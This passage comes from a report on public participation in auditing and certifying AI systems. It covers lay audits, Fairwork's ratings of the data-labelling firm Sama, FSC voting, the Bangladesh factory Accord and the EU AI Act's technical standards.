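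| Pranav and colleagues | 16 | Four types of AI system | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | 22 | Generative AI in schools | None |
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | Eight language models | None |

No row compares experts and non-experts who audited the same system for the same number of hours. IndieLabel comes closest, but the earlier experts did not have that software, and they might also have found the reclaimed slurs with it and another afternoon. The comparison with published lists of harms is weaker because the lists are general, and an expert examining SPARRA might well think of effects that no list contains. Experts had already found bias in SPARRA before PHAWM began, according to Responsible AI UK, though they could use patient data that the public cannot see.

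Jackson and colleagues introduced participants to Eric, a fictional social worker who demonstrates how to audit a hiring system, and then asked them to judge scenarios of AI in public services. Participants rated the risks in much the same order of severity as experts had. This is good evidence that ordinary people can tell a serious risk from a minor one, but it doesn't show that they add anything, since a government could have got a similar ranking from the experts. Participants also tended to notice bias without making it a priority for redesign. The researchers wrote Eric as a compassionate advocate for people in insecure housing, which may have influenced what participants thought a good auditor should care about.

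A case from outside the laboratory is more persuasive. In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the software that cropped pictures for previews seemed to keep white faces in the frame more often than Black ones, and they posted dozens of examples. Twitter replied that it had tested the software for bias before launch and found none. It then tested again on a larger scale, and in May 2021 reported a small difference in favour of white people and a larger one in favour of women. By then it had changed its product to show most pictures whole. Non-experts had found a bias that the company's experts missed, but it took a controlled test to measure it, and it was smaller than the users' most striking examples suggested.

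The non-experts may have succeeded partly because there were more of them. If each layperson has a 10% chance of noticing a certain problem, there is an 83% chance that at least one person in a group of 17 will notice it. For two experts who are each four times as likely to notice it, the chance is 64%. The laypeople would therefore do better as a group even without special insight. A fair experiment would give both groups the same budget, mix their findings, and have judges decide which are real without knowing which group each came from.

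The evidence supports the modest claim that non-experts can find real problems that a particular team of experts has missed. The argument for involving them is strongest where a fault depends on language, culture or daily life. Nobody has yet measured how often non-experts find such problems, or whether a few more experts would have done as well for the same money.

### Small groups that disagree

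A workshop of 17 people can easily miss a problem that few people are in a position to notice. If only one person in 50 would notice it, perhaps because they use a wheelchair or speak a minority language, a random group of 17 has a 29% chance of including at least one such person, while a random group of 110 has an 89% chance. PHAWM's decision to select participants for variety was therefore sensible, although it means the group cannot be used to estimate what the public thinks on average.

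Small groups can also agree because of how an audit is run. In the queer community audit, all four groups traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. Pranav and colleagues point out that the groups had only 30 minutes and used the same worksheet, which guided them through each stage of development with questions. Their agreement may owe as much to the worksheet as to the systems. The groups also audited types of system rather than named products, so no developer could be asked to respond.

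Disagreement between participants can be just as informative. Jackson and colleagues found that individual participants applied their ideas of fairness consistently while adjusting to each scenario, so their disagreements were often about values, which more training would not have resolved. The Digital Humanities Institute lists conflicting ideas of fairness among the problems PHAWM has to solve, and warns that the choice of measure can lead to "fairwashing". For example, an instigator with twelve sets of criteria could publish only the four that its product passes. The simplest protection would be to publish all twelve, with a note of who set each one and why.

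### Who does the work, and for what pay

PHAWM paid participants £40 for each two-hour SPARRA workshop, or £20 an hour. The UK minimum wage was £11.44 at the time, though participants also had to travel. These payments are trivial for a £3.5 million project, but they would soon become expensive for an advice charity that followed the participants' recommendation to run an audit every time a system changed.

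Carnegie Mellon University warns that relying on volunteers, as Wikipedia does, risks exploiting unpaid labour, and the WeAudit team is working on a way to pay people without technical training. The usual alternative is a bounty, which pays only for reports that the developer accepts. Bounties are cheap for developers, but they reward people who already know how to prove a fault. A participant who spends an evening documenting how an image generator portrays disabled people may get nothing if the judges think the harm is too vague. Hourly pay is fairer to her, but it gives participants less incentive to search thoroughly for faults.

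The Eticas Foundation objects more broadly to both bounties and audits by individual users. It argues that they shift the burden of auditing onto people who may lack the technical knowledge to build a case, and that they exclude communities with poor internet access. PHAWM's workbench partly addresses the first problem by guiding people through the steps. The second is harder for any screen-based tool to solve, and the people who audited SPARRA ranked harm to patients with few resources first.

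## Certifying the work behind AI: Fairwork and the data-labelling firm Sama

PHAWM has not yet settled what it would certify. Fairwork, which also rated Uber and Cabify, already offers a certificate for AI, but it covers the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content. These workers might outline pedestrians in thousands of pictures so that software can recognise them, or read violent posts so that software can filter them. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) identified 116 outsourcing firms that do such work, 94% of which have at least some of their operations in the Global South. A Fairwork certificate is not evidence about whether the finished model is accurate, fair or safe.

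The Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center set up Fairwork in 2018 to rate gig-work platforms. It has since become a separate non-profit.

### Five principles and ten points

Fairwork judges AI suppliers on five principles, each worth two points. A company can get the second point only if it has the first.

| Principle | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| Fair pay | At least the minimum wage for all hours worked, paid on time | At least the local living wage |
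| Fair conditions | Protection from strain, traumatic content and other risks of the task | Paid leave and help with health care |
| Fair contracts | A clear contract, lasting as long as the project | Permanent jobs on offer after three years, and severance pay |
| Fair management | No bullying or retaliation, and a right to appeal | Limits on surveillance, and explanations of automated decisions |
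| Fair representation | Freedom to organise, and a stated willingness to bargain | A recognised union or similar body, or a real role for workers in running the company |

Fairwork withholds a point when it lacks enough evidence to award it, so a company can score zero without breaking every rule.

Researchers study contracts and other documents, question managers, and speak to workers in confidence. They pay the workers more than the local living wage for their time. Each source of evidence is a check on the others. For example, a company's policy may promise overtime pay, but its workers know whether they receive it.

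The researchers then give a provisional score, and outside reviewers score an anonymised summary of the evidence. Once the two groups agree on a result, the company can submit more evidence or change its policies before the score becomes final. This gives managers a good reason to fix problems quickly, but the published score may depend on policies only weeks old.

In its latest assessment of Sama, Fairwork (2025) names two external reviewers but also lists both among its own team members, so they are less external than the term suggests.

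Fairwork consults workers, in the sense used earlier, but they have no vote on the score. It asked unions, governments and companies to comment on the principles, and revised them after fieldwork with workers.

### Sama's first rating

Sama labels images and other data, mostly in Kenya and Uganda, for AI developers. It recruits people who have lived in poverty or had little access to formal jobs, and markets itself as an ethical supplier. It is also a B Corp, a certification for companies that meet a broad social and environmental standard. In early 2023, after public criticism of its working conditions, Sama invited Fairwork to assess it. Sama did not fund the study and could not veto the findings.

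*Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, 2023) describes 46 interviews and two weeks of fieldwork at three Sama offices. Sama invited some of the workers, and the researchers found others through personal contacts, without the company's knowledge. This matters because workers their employer has invited may be careful about what they say.

Many workers had contracts of one or three months, and some had been renewing them for years. Managers could get rid of workers by letting their contracts lapse, so those who missed targets or complained feared for their jobs. Workers also described unpaid overtime, sexual harassment and a "culture of fear". Some women said that Sama had let pregnant colleagues go shortly before their due dates, depriving them of maternity leave. The daily target of one woman in Gulu, in northern Uganda, had risen from 500 tasks to 800, and she had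 worked seven days a week for over a year.

In August 2023 the researchers told Sama that it appeared to meet none of the principles. By December it had 5 points out of 10 and had made or promised 24 changes, including a living wage for everyone, longer contracts, a limit on weekly hours and an end to screen-monitoring software. Its senior managers said they had not known how common one-month contracts were, so they may have learned this from the researchers rather than from their own staff.

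Sama's score rose by five points in four months, largely because of documents and commitments the company supplied after the fieldwork. Cant and colleagues withheld the points for management until a later study could confirm that the culture had changed, but they awarded both points for pay because of a new overtime policy and a wage commitment.

### What the follow-up added

Fairwork began a follow-up in 2024. Sama agreed to take part but refused access to its sites and did not allow a survey of all its staff. Unions and worker groups, including the Data Labelers Association, helped Fairwork find participants instead, and the researchers chose 32 current or recent workers. In October 2025, Fairwork gave Sama a final score of 3 out of 10.

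| Principle | August 2023 | December 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair pay | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fair conditions | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fair contracts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair management | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair representation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Two years after Sama's December 2023 rating, Fairwork could not confirm that the company had carried out seven of its 24 commitments. Sama had not made one-year contracts the default, as it promised in 2023, and it introduced the time off in lieu of overtime it had also promised only during the follow-up. Workers said that some of their time was still unpaid, including time spent on meetings, corrections and wellness sessions. The 2023 rating alone had made Sama look like a success, and Cant and colleagues presented it as a positive example.

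The 2025 rating alone does not show the progress Sama had made. The company had stopped using the screen-monitoring software, and workers' contracts now lasted as long as their projects.

Fairwork had become stricter by the time Sama's score fell from 5 to 3, so the fall does not show that conditions got worse. Fairwork now gave points only for existing policies and practices or for promises that had led to concrete improvements. Sama lost the living-wage point because its calculation left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants. It lost the safety-net point because workers on casual contracts did not get paid leave or health insurance. Both problems concern company-wide rules and are visible in management's own evidence, so the refusal of site access and the choice of interviewees probably had little effect on the score.

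But Fairwork did not apply its stricter rule evenly. After workers reported unpaid overtime, Sama rewrote its policy to count meetings and similar activities as paid time, and Fairwork accepted the change as enough for the first pay point. Only another round of interviews could show whether workers received the money. Sama also raised its minimum salaries, but only by 2% in Kenya, to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, and by 4% to 5% in Uganda.

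The 32 interviewees are about 1% of Sama's workforce in the two countries. Like the Uber drivers who volunteered their records, they may have more grievances than their colleagues. The staff survey would have helped show how common the problems were, which makes Sama's refusal hard to defend.

Independent evidence about Sama is limited. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a collaboration with a union of African data workers, treats continuing lawsuits and worker protests as signs that the problems persist. But several of the lawsuits concern content moderation, which Sama stopped doing in March 2023, before Fairwork's first visit. The interviews are better evidence about conditions since then.

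### Three other suppliers

Fairwork has used the same principles to assess other data-work companies.

| Company | Workers assessed | Evidence from workers | Changes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appen, Philippines | about 1,400 | 129 survey responses, 14 interviews | 15 | 4 |
| Humans in the Loop, Bulgaria and partners abroad | about 125 active per quarter | 19 survey responses, 6 interviews | 14 | 6 |
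| Tinkogroup, mostly Ukraine | about 55 | 23 survey responses, 8 interviews | 15 | not published |

Appen allowed a site visit and a staff survey, so Fairwork (2025) could report how common some problems were. For example, 57% of respondents worried always or most of the time about covering their living costs. But the scores are hard to compare between companies. Appen got 4 points although its data workers have no paid leave, even for sickness, in their first year. It got both management points, which require that workers can raise concerns without being punished, although one interviewee said he had seen people lose their jobs after complaining. Sama got no management points, partly because its workers described fearing similar consequences.

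The most useful evidence of harm comes from Humans in the Loop, which gives work to refugees and people in conflict zones. It promised at least €4 an hour, but workers received less because of deductions by local partners and banks and losses in currency conversion. During the assessment, the company began asking a sample of workers each quarter how much money had reached them, and found that some could be losing up to 40%. It then raised the minimum to €5 an hour and limited deductions to 10%. If it publishes the quarterly results, outsiders will be able to see whether the losses fall.

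Tinkogroup adopted several new policies, but its workers' average earnings remained below local estimates of a living wage. Fairwork (2026) did not publish a score, although its report describes public scores as a source of accountability.

### From ratings to certificates

Clients' demands for low prices and fast delivery limit how much suppliers can improve working conditions. The woman in Gulu worked seven days a week because of client demand, and an Appen worker recalled managers saying, "The client is the client; they pay us." Fairwork therefore awards its certificate to the lead firm, the company that commissions the work. A client of Sama could get a certificate for a particular project if Fairwork had assessed both the client's purchasing and the conditions at Sama.

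Fairwork's *Certification for the human labour behind AI* describes two levels:

- **Fairwork Onboard** lasts 12 months. Fairwork must have assessed the project and heard from workers, and the company must accept the findings and agree to a binding corrective action plan.
- **Fairwork Endorsed** requires the company to carry out the plan and remedy the harms, and Fairwork to verify that workers are better off. It lasts as long as progress continues.

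The listed requirements for Onboard don't include a minimum score, so a company could hold it while its supplier met none of the five principles. This is defensible for a scheme meant to attract companies with serious problems, but customers who see the logo may assume conditions are already good.

Fairwork gives conflicting accounts of which companies can get its Onboard badge. Its *Certification Pathways* reserves badges for companies that pursue full certification, while its *Building Fair AI Supply Chains* offers Onboard to those that buy only an audit and an action plan. Under the second account, a company could display the badge without signing up for a follow-up.

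A certification cannot go ahead if a supplier denies access, if someone obstructs contact with workers, or if the proposed project is too narrow for a credible assessment. Fairwork can also suspend or revoke a certificate later. These safeguards are sensible, but they could leave the public knowing less. If Sama had refused site access during a certification, the process would have stopped, and the client could have kept quiet about it. The public rating, by contrast, went ahead without access, and Fairwork published the score of 3 out of 10.

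Confidentiality makes this problem worse. According to Fairwork, audit reports stay confidential unless the company chooses to publish them. Even for a certified project, Fairwork publishes its findings only by agreement. A company could therefore buy an audit, learn that its supplier doesn't pay for overtime, and tell nobody.

It is too early to judge the certificates by their results. The two case studies Fairwork uses to promote them describe earlier ratings of suppliers, Sama and Humans in the Loop, not certifications of lead firms. The Sama case study covers the first assessment but leaves out the follow-up. In August 2026, Fairwork's rating page for Sama still showed the points from 2023.

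### When the client pays the certifier

Companies did not pay for the ratings of Sama, Appen or Tinkogroup, and German government money supported the more recent ones. But a company that wants a certificate gets a quote from Fairwork and pays for it. A certifier that depends on fees has a reason to avoid upsetting its clients, since a company that fails may not come back. The same conflict of interest arises when hiring-software firms fund audits of their own products, and forestry and farm certifiers have faced it for decades.

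Fairwork says it has no commercial stake in the outcome of a certification. It is a non-profit with no shareholders to reward, and a lenient decision could damage its academic reputation. But it needs income to run the programme, and a reputation for denying clients certification could reduce that income.

A second conflict comes from the services Fairwork sells. It helps companies design their action plans and trains their staff, then judges whether the plans have worked. Fairwork would be embarrassed to conclude that a plan it had helped write had failed.

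Fairwork could reduce these risks by leaving the advice to someone else, and by publishing its fees and every decision to refuse or withdraw a certificate. An outside body could also accredit Fairwork. Paying certifiers from a common pool, which researchers have tested in an experiment with factory auditors, would address the conflict of interest more directly.

### Counting improvements

Fairwork advertises "440+ verified improvements delivered" and more than 16 million "workers whose conditions improved". The first figure seems to come from the total in Fairwork's *Impact*, which reports that 88 companies "have agreed to make" 443 changes, not that they have made them.

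The 2022 list in Fairwork's *Platform Changes* has a column headed "Commitment/action", so promises count towards the total. Fairwork reported 24 "changes" at Sama in 2023, but two years later it could not confirm seven of them. Sama may not be typical. Fairwork rates many platforms repeatedly, so it could probably calculate how many promises companies have kept.

The total also counts every change equally. Sama's 22 changes in 2025 include both the increase in its minimum salaries and some new examples in its whistleblowing policy. Tinkogroup's 15 include removing a clause from one document that allowed it to end a contract "for any reason", although another agreement with the same workers still contained it. Of the 443 changes, 140 concern management, 65 concern pay and only 37 concern representation.

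The number of workers is even harder to interpret. Fairwork gives no calculation alongside the 16 million and calls its totals "illustrative". If the figure includes everyone registered with a platform that changed its rules, clarifying one sentence in the terms of a platform with a million registered users could add a million people to the total, including many who haven't worked there for years.

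The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fairer gig work* repeats the claim that Fairwork has improved millions of lives, but the institute helped found the project. No independent evaluation of the totals seems to exist. Fairwork has clearly persuaded many companies to change their rules, but how much their workers have benefited is unknown.

### Fairly Trained and consent for training data

Other certificates cover the data itself. Ed Newton-Rex left Stability AI, a company that makes generative models, in 2023 because he disagreed with its view that training on copyrighted work without permission was fair use. In January 2024 he launched Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI models whose developers have the right to use their training data. Developers can meet this requirement by licensing the material, owning it, or using works in the public domain or under a suitable open licence.

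Fairly Trained sets these criteria itself. Its early supporters included Universal Music Group and the Association of American Publishers, which have an interest in making AI companies buy licences. The criteria require consent from the rights holder, who may not be the person who made the work. If a record label licenses a singer's old albums against her wishes, a model trained on them could still qualify.

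The developer pays for this certificate too. At launch, annual fees ranged from $500 to $6,000 depending on revenue. The assessment relies on the developer's written account of its data, and nobody comparable to Fairwork's anonymous workers can contradict it, because a singer usually can't tell whether a model was trained on her songs.

The first nine certificates went mostly to small companies that generate music. A language model trained largely on legal documents was certified in March 2024. These developers had already chosen to use data they had rights to, so the certificate helped customers find them but did not necessarily change what they did. There is little evidence on whether it has led other companies to buy licences or artists to earn more.

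### ForHumanity's volunteers

ForHumanity, a non-profit that the former financier Ryan Carrier founded in 2016, lets anyone who accepts its code of conduct volunteer to draft detailed audit criteria. Many of the criteria are based on laws such as the EU's data protection rules and its AI Act. Drafting them takes free time and specialist knowledge, so lawyers and compliance staff are likely to have more influence than a warehouse worker whose shifts an algorithm sets.

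ForHumanity trains and certifies individual auditors and licenses its criteria to firms that check AI systems against them, but does not audit companies itself. The company that owns the system pays the auditor, but ForHumanity's rules forbid an auditor from also advising the same client on how to pass, a separation that Fairwork's certification lacks.

Open drafting can catch omissions that a small committee would miss, but it does not guarantee that companies will use the criteria or that auditors will apply them strictly. ForHumanity has produced thousands of criteria, but there is far less public evidence about what happened to the systems that auditors checked against them. A public register of completed audits, including failures, would make ForHumanity's effect much easier to judge.

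## Certificates with public participation in farming, forestry and garment factories

Fairwork's certificates are new, but farming, forestry and clothing have older schemes in which outsiders share control. Organic farmers certify one another, campaigners and timber companies vote on the rules of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), and unions helped run an agreement to repair garment factories in Bangladesh.

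### Farmers who inspect one another

Hiring an outside body to certify a farm as organic can cost more than a smallholder can afford, as Ninnin and Lemeilleur (2024) note in *Common property regimes in participatory guarantee systems (PGS)*. In a Participatory Guarantee System (PGS), farmers do the work themselves, often with their customers. May (2019), in *PGS Guidelines*, describes the usual procedure for IFOAM – Organics International, the global federation of organic farming groups:

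1. Farmers, consumers and other members agree on the rules. Many groups adopt a national organic standard for what farmers may do on their land, then write their own rules on visits, paperwork and penalties.
2. Each farmer pledges to follow the rules, on video if she cannot write, and supplies a map and description of her farm.
3. At least once a year, other farmers visit with a checklist, sometimes bringing a consumer. They look for breaches, discuss how the farmer could improve, and write a report.
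4. A committee representing the different kinds of member reads the report, sets deadlines for corrections and decides on the certificate.
5. Anyone who breaks the rules faces penalties that members agreed in advance. Missing receipts lead to a reminder or warning, repeated lapses to suspension, and a banned pesticide to removal from the scheme. Fraud can bring a permanent ban. Farmers can appeal.

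Neighbours who inspect each other's farms may go easy on a friend or be harsh on a rival. Nature & Progrès, a French group, therefore sends one farmer and one consumer to each farm and rotates them so that two farmers don't inspect each other. Rotation is harder in small groups, such as Bolivia's 45 initiatives, which have only about six certified farmers each. But neighbours pass the farm all year, so they might notice a sprayer that isn't there on the day a hired inspector visits.

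Nature & Progrès charges 0.3% of a farm's turnover and expects two and a half days of work a year. A farm with sales of €80,000 would pay €240. If the farmer values her time at €120 a day, her work is worth €300, more than the fee. This suits people with more time than money, but May warns that volunteers eventually burn out and that a growing scheme has to pay its key people. Many of the French farmers also pay for conventional certification, because without it they cannot legally call their produce organic or claim organic subsidies.

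IFOAM's 2024 survey found 343 participatory guarantee initiatives, 272 of them operational, up from 223 and 166 in 2019. *Participatory Guarantee Systems* (De Jorge, 2025) reports 1,972,966 certified farmers on about 1.3 million hectares. India has 98% of these farmers, nearly all of them in a government programme, and the rest of the world has about 40,000. The global total is therefore better evidence of how far cheap certification has spread than of how many farmers help write the rules.

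There is much less evidence on whether certified farmers comply. The survey counts certificates, and the guidelines come from an organisation that promotes the method. A good test would compare pesticide residues in unannounced crop samples from peer-certified, conventionally certified and uncertified farms. Without large studies of that kind, the best-supported advantage of a PGS is that poor farmers can afford it.

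### How one chamber can block a forestry rule

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, sets a standard for managing forests and lets companies put its label on wood and paper that meet its rules. Auditing firms check certified forests every year, and a certificate lasts five years. FSC has more than 1,000 members, both people and organisations, and each belongs to an economic, social or environmental chamber. A timber company would join the economic chamber, a union the social one and a conservation charity the environmental one.

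According to FSC's *Governance*, each chamber holds a third of the votes, and members from the global North and South each hold half of their chamber's share. This prevents companies from gaining control by signing up more members. FSC's (2025) rules for its latest General Assembly require a motion to win more than half of the votes in every chamber and two-thirds overall. Members with more than half of each chamber's voting power must also take part.

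In October 2022, FSC members voted on Motion 30, which would have required companies to trace certified wood through the supply chain to keep uncertified wood out. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at "make or break" FSC meeting in Bali* gives the overall result and the figures for two chambers. The social chamber's figure can be calculated from these because the chambers have equal weight.

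| Chamber | In favour | Points towards the overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 90% | 30.0 |
| Social | about 86% | 28.7 |
| Economic | 46% | 15.3 |
| Overall | 74% | 74.0 |

The motion easily passed the two-thirds test but failed because it won 46% of the economic chamber's vote, four points short of half. Those four points made up 1.3% of the total vote. The split between North and South can also matter. The chamber's result would have been the same 46% if 60% of its northern vote and 32% of its southern vote had been in favour.

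Ewan Brown of Kingfisher, the British retailer that proposed the motion, remembers instead that the economic chamber missed its quorum by a few votes (Holst, 2025, *Be brave, be part of the solution*). In both accounts, this chamber stopped the motion.

Kingfisher then rewrote the proposal to address concerns about cost and data security, adding a preliminary study and longer deadlines. Members passed the new version in October 2025. It commits FSC to "gradually phase in" a digital system for checking volumes of certified wood (FSC, 2025). The veto delayed the rule by at least three years and weakened it, although the new version may be easier for small producers to follow.

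Campaigners can use the same veto. In 2022, 73% of the economic chamber supported a way to expel members who denigrated FSC, but the other two chambers rejected it. Earthsight, which had coordinated a critical open letter, calls this fortunate. But the veto also makes existing faults harder to fix. Loggers choose and pay the firms that audit them, much as companies pay Fairwork for certification. A report that FSC commissioned acknowledged that this threatened the system's integrity. Members discussed the problem in 2021 but did not resolve it. Motions in 2025 on the integrity of certification, the oversight of auditors and a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples are not on FSC's (2025) list of adopted motions.

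Seats for environmental groups don't guarantee stricter rules either. FSC used to exclude plantations that had replaced natural forest after 1994. In 2022 members moved the cutoff to 2020, with 90% of the environmental chamber in favour. Supporters argued that readmitting the excluded companies could force them to compensate communities harmed by the clearances. The Rainforest Action Network, a campaign group, thought the change would let notorious companies regain the label.

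### Do certified forests do better?

Researchers try to compare certified forests with similar uncertified ones. Comparing them with all uncertified forests would be misleading, because a company that already manages its forest well has less to change and is more likely to apply for certification.

*FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues, 2024) compares seven certified logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, each paired with an uncertified one. Cameras at 474 places took nearly 1.3 million photographs and recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified forests. Mammals over 100 kg, such as elephants and gorillas, appeared 2.7 times as often, but there was no difference for animals under 10 kg.

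This pattern fits the idea that certification reduces hunting, since hunting affects large animals most. FSC-certified companies close old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat and pay for patrols, and the researchers found fewer signs of hunting in their forests. However, the study has no counts from before certification, so some of these forests may already have had more elephants. One certified company refused access, and its forest might have had worse results. The researchers also say they cannot tell which of the companies' measures made the difference.

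Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests* reports that Zwerts has since put forward a motion on forests without roads or settlements, which FSC members approved. This involvement in FSC's politics is a reason to want other teams to repeat the study, though it doesn't undermine the photographs.

The evidence on forest loss is more mixed. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, compared villages in four certified concessions in Indonesian Borneo with similar villages in uncertified ones. They estimated that certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008 and made villages less likely to report air pollution. It had no clear effect on fires, and the area of forest with holes in it grew by an average of 4 square kilometres. Most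 of the certificates dated from around 2006, so they had only about two years to take effect.

*Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Planter, 2015) matched certified forests in Mexico with similar uncertified ones and found no statistically detectable effect on deforestation. It concluded that any effect may be limited, but did not rule out that certification changes how people manage forests.

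These results are compatible. A logging company that fells selected trees and keeps its concession has little reason to clear the whole forest, so certification may have little clearance to prevent, but it could still change how many animals hunters kill. None of the studies can show whether the three chambers contributed to any benefit, because every certified forest follows rules from the same organisation. The practical measures, such as closed roads and patrols, are the more likely cause.

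### Garment factories that passed their audits

The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed several garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditing firms had carried out social audits, which check working conditions against a voluntary code, at two or more of the factories. TÜV Rheinland, which had audited one of them, later said that assessing the strength of the building was outside its remit. After cracks appeared in the building the day before the collapse, a bank on a lower floor kept its staff away, but factory managers ordered garment workers back inside.

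Seven months earlier, a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi had killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits. Only weeks before the fire, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a labour standard that covers fire safety. A broader standard might have helped at Rana Plaza, but in Karachi the inspection failed even though the standard was adequate. Workers could have told an inspector about the locked exits if they had felt safe doing so.

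### What the Bangladesh Accord changed

Within weeks of the collapse, clothing brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers. It did not offer shoppers a label. Brands and unions each had three seats on its steering committee, under a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, so workers' representatives and companies made decisions jointly. Four labour rights groups signed as witnesses, without votes.

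Brands that signed were legally bound to require suppliers to make repairs, ensure that suppliers could afford them, and stop buying from any factory that refused. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and they brought two cases in 2016. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, most of which went towards repairs. Ordinary social audits give workers no comparable way to make a brand pay.

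The Accord's engineers inspected each factory for fire, electrical and structural dangers. They published the results under the factory's name, along with a corrective action plan. Any union, journalist or rival buyer could look up whether the owner had replaced a lockable exit door by the agreed date.

Factories had fixed about 85% of the problems found in the first inspections by the time the original five-year agreement ended in 2018, and more than 90% two years later. This is a much better record than Fairwork can show for its promised changes, because engineers went back to check the repairs. But these percentages count a missing exit sign the same as an overloaded column. Costly work such as fitting fire alarms and sprinklers tended to take longest, so the remaining problems were probably more dangerous than average.

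The number of lives the repairs saved is harder to estimate, because disasters as large as Rana Plaza are so rare that a decade without one could be luck. Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath (2023) used national surveys to compare garment workers with workers in other Bangladeshi industries, and found that garment workers' conditions improved markedly after the collapse. Their result reflects all the international scrutiny that followed, not just the Accord.

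The Accord's union seats may not explain its factory repairs. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, in which unions did not share control. When it closed in 2018, it reported that 93% of repairs were complete. Both programmes used qualified engineers, published repair plans and cut off factories that refused to cooperate, so these features are the most likely causes of the repairs. However, the Alliance might have been less ambitious without competition from the Accord. Union control probably mattered more for enforcement against the brands than for the repairs.

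The Accord also missed dangers outside its standard. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory the Accord covered, and killed 13 people. The Accord's inspections had not included boilers, and it began work on a boiler programme after the explosion.

In 2020 the Accord handed its work in Bangladesh to a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, in which factory owners, brands and unions each hold a third of the board seats. Under the Accord, unions had held half of the seats, and the owners whose factories need repairs had no vote.

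### What would work for AI

Organic inspectors can visit once a year because farms change slowly, but a software company can replace its product the night after an audit without changing its name. An AI certificate should therefore name a version of the product and lapse when the company changes anything that could affect the results. The company could rerun the auditor's tests after every update, which is far cheaper than sending engineers back to 1,600 factories. Affected people can't meet every week to judge the results, but they could set limits in advance. A claimants' panel, for example, could decide what share of honest claims a benefits tool may stop, and meet again only when a test result exceeds that limit.

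Buyers also need to know that the AI system they get is the certified version. FSC members spent years arguing over how to keep uncertified wood out of the supply chain, and software is easier to swap than wood. Inspectors would therefore need the right to run unannounced tests on the system that customers use.

A contract like the Accord's could work well for public bodies. Fifty councils that use the same benefits software could agree to publish the software's faults, help pay to fix them, and stop buying it if the vendor missed the deadlines. Claimants' groups could have half the seats on the committee and the right to take a council to arbitration. Such a contract would be less effective against a company with millions of individual customers, or one with few competitors. The clothing brands could threaten to leave a factory because they had many others to choose from.

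Peer inspection suits organisations that use AI better than those that develop it. Two hospitals with the same prediction software could visit each other and compare which patients it missed, and patients could join them as consumers do on French farms. Rival developers would be reluctant to show each other their models. Patients would need more help than farmers do, because a banned pesticide in a shed is easy to recognise, while a gap in error rates can only be found in the records.

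The people who run an AI scheme would also have to settle arguments that the Accord's engineers mostly avoided. Engineers can calculate how much weight a column will bear, but Amsterdam's officials could not calculate which measure of fairness to use. Separate chambers would let affected people block a measure that doesn't show the harm they care about. If developers had a chamber too, they could block a stricter measure, as the timber trade did. A voluntary scheme that denied developers a veto might get tougher rules but fewer members.

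Software is easier to repair, since one update can correct a fault for every customer at once, whereas each Bangladeshi factory had to install its own fire doors. But a bad update spreads just as fast, so an annual visit could come months after the software had harmed people in every city that used it.

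## Who writes the standards: civil society and the technical standards for the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, unlike the Forest Stewardship Council's rules, which timber companies need to follow only if they want its label. But private standards organisations are writing much of the act's technical detail. The act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses benefit claims. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative", but the act doesn't specify how to measure that.

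Harmonised standards fill these gaps. A provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, doesn't have to follow them. If it does, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standards cover, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. A charity might want providers of benefits software to check how often it wrongly flags lone parents. If the standard doesn't require that check, a provider can skip it and still be presumed to comply.

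### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The EU has regulated products this way since 1985. The European Commission described the procedure for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The dates below are for EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act.

1. The Commission requests standards. Its first request on AI went to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and it issued a new one in 2025. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN.
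2. A committee writes a draft. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. National bodies appoint experts to its working groups, which try to reach consensus. Commission officials attend and advise but do not draft.
3. The draft goes out for public enquiry, and anyone can comment through a national body.
4. The national bodies vote. The vote on EN 18286 closed in June 2026, and CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July.
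5. The Commission checks the standard against the act. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only then does the presumption apply. EN 18286 reached this stage in October 2026.
6. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its testing, documentation and record-keeping. A company can keep excellent records of a system that treats people badly, so much depends on the standards for risk management, data and other matters, which had not been published when EN 18286 appeared. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says that EN 18286 "changes everything".

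The delay has already changed the law. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the European Parliament and Council (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They gave the late standards as one of the reasons. Companies would have found it hard to comply without the standards, but job applicants and claimants have to wait at least 16 more months for protection. They may wait longer, because a system already on sale by the new date is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. (The original act gave systems meant for public authorities a final deadline of August 2030.)

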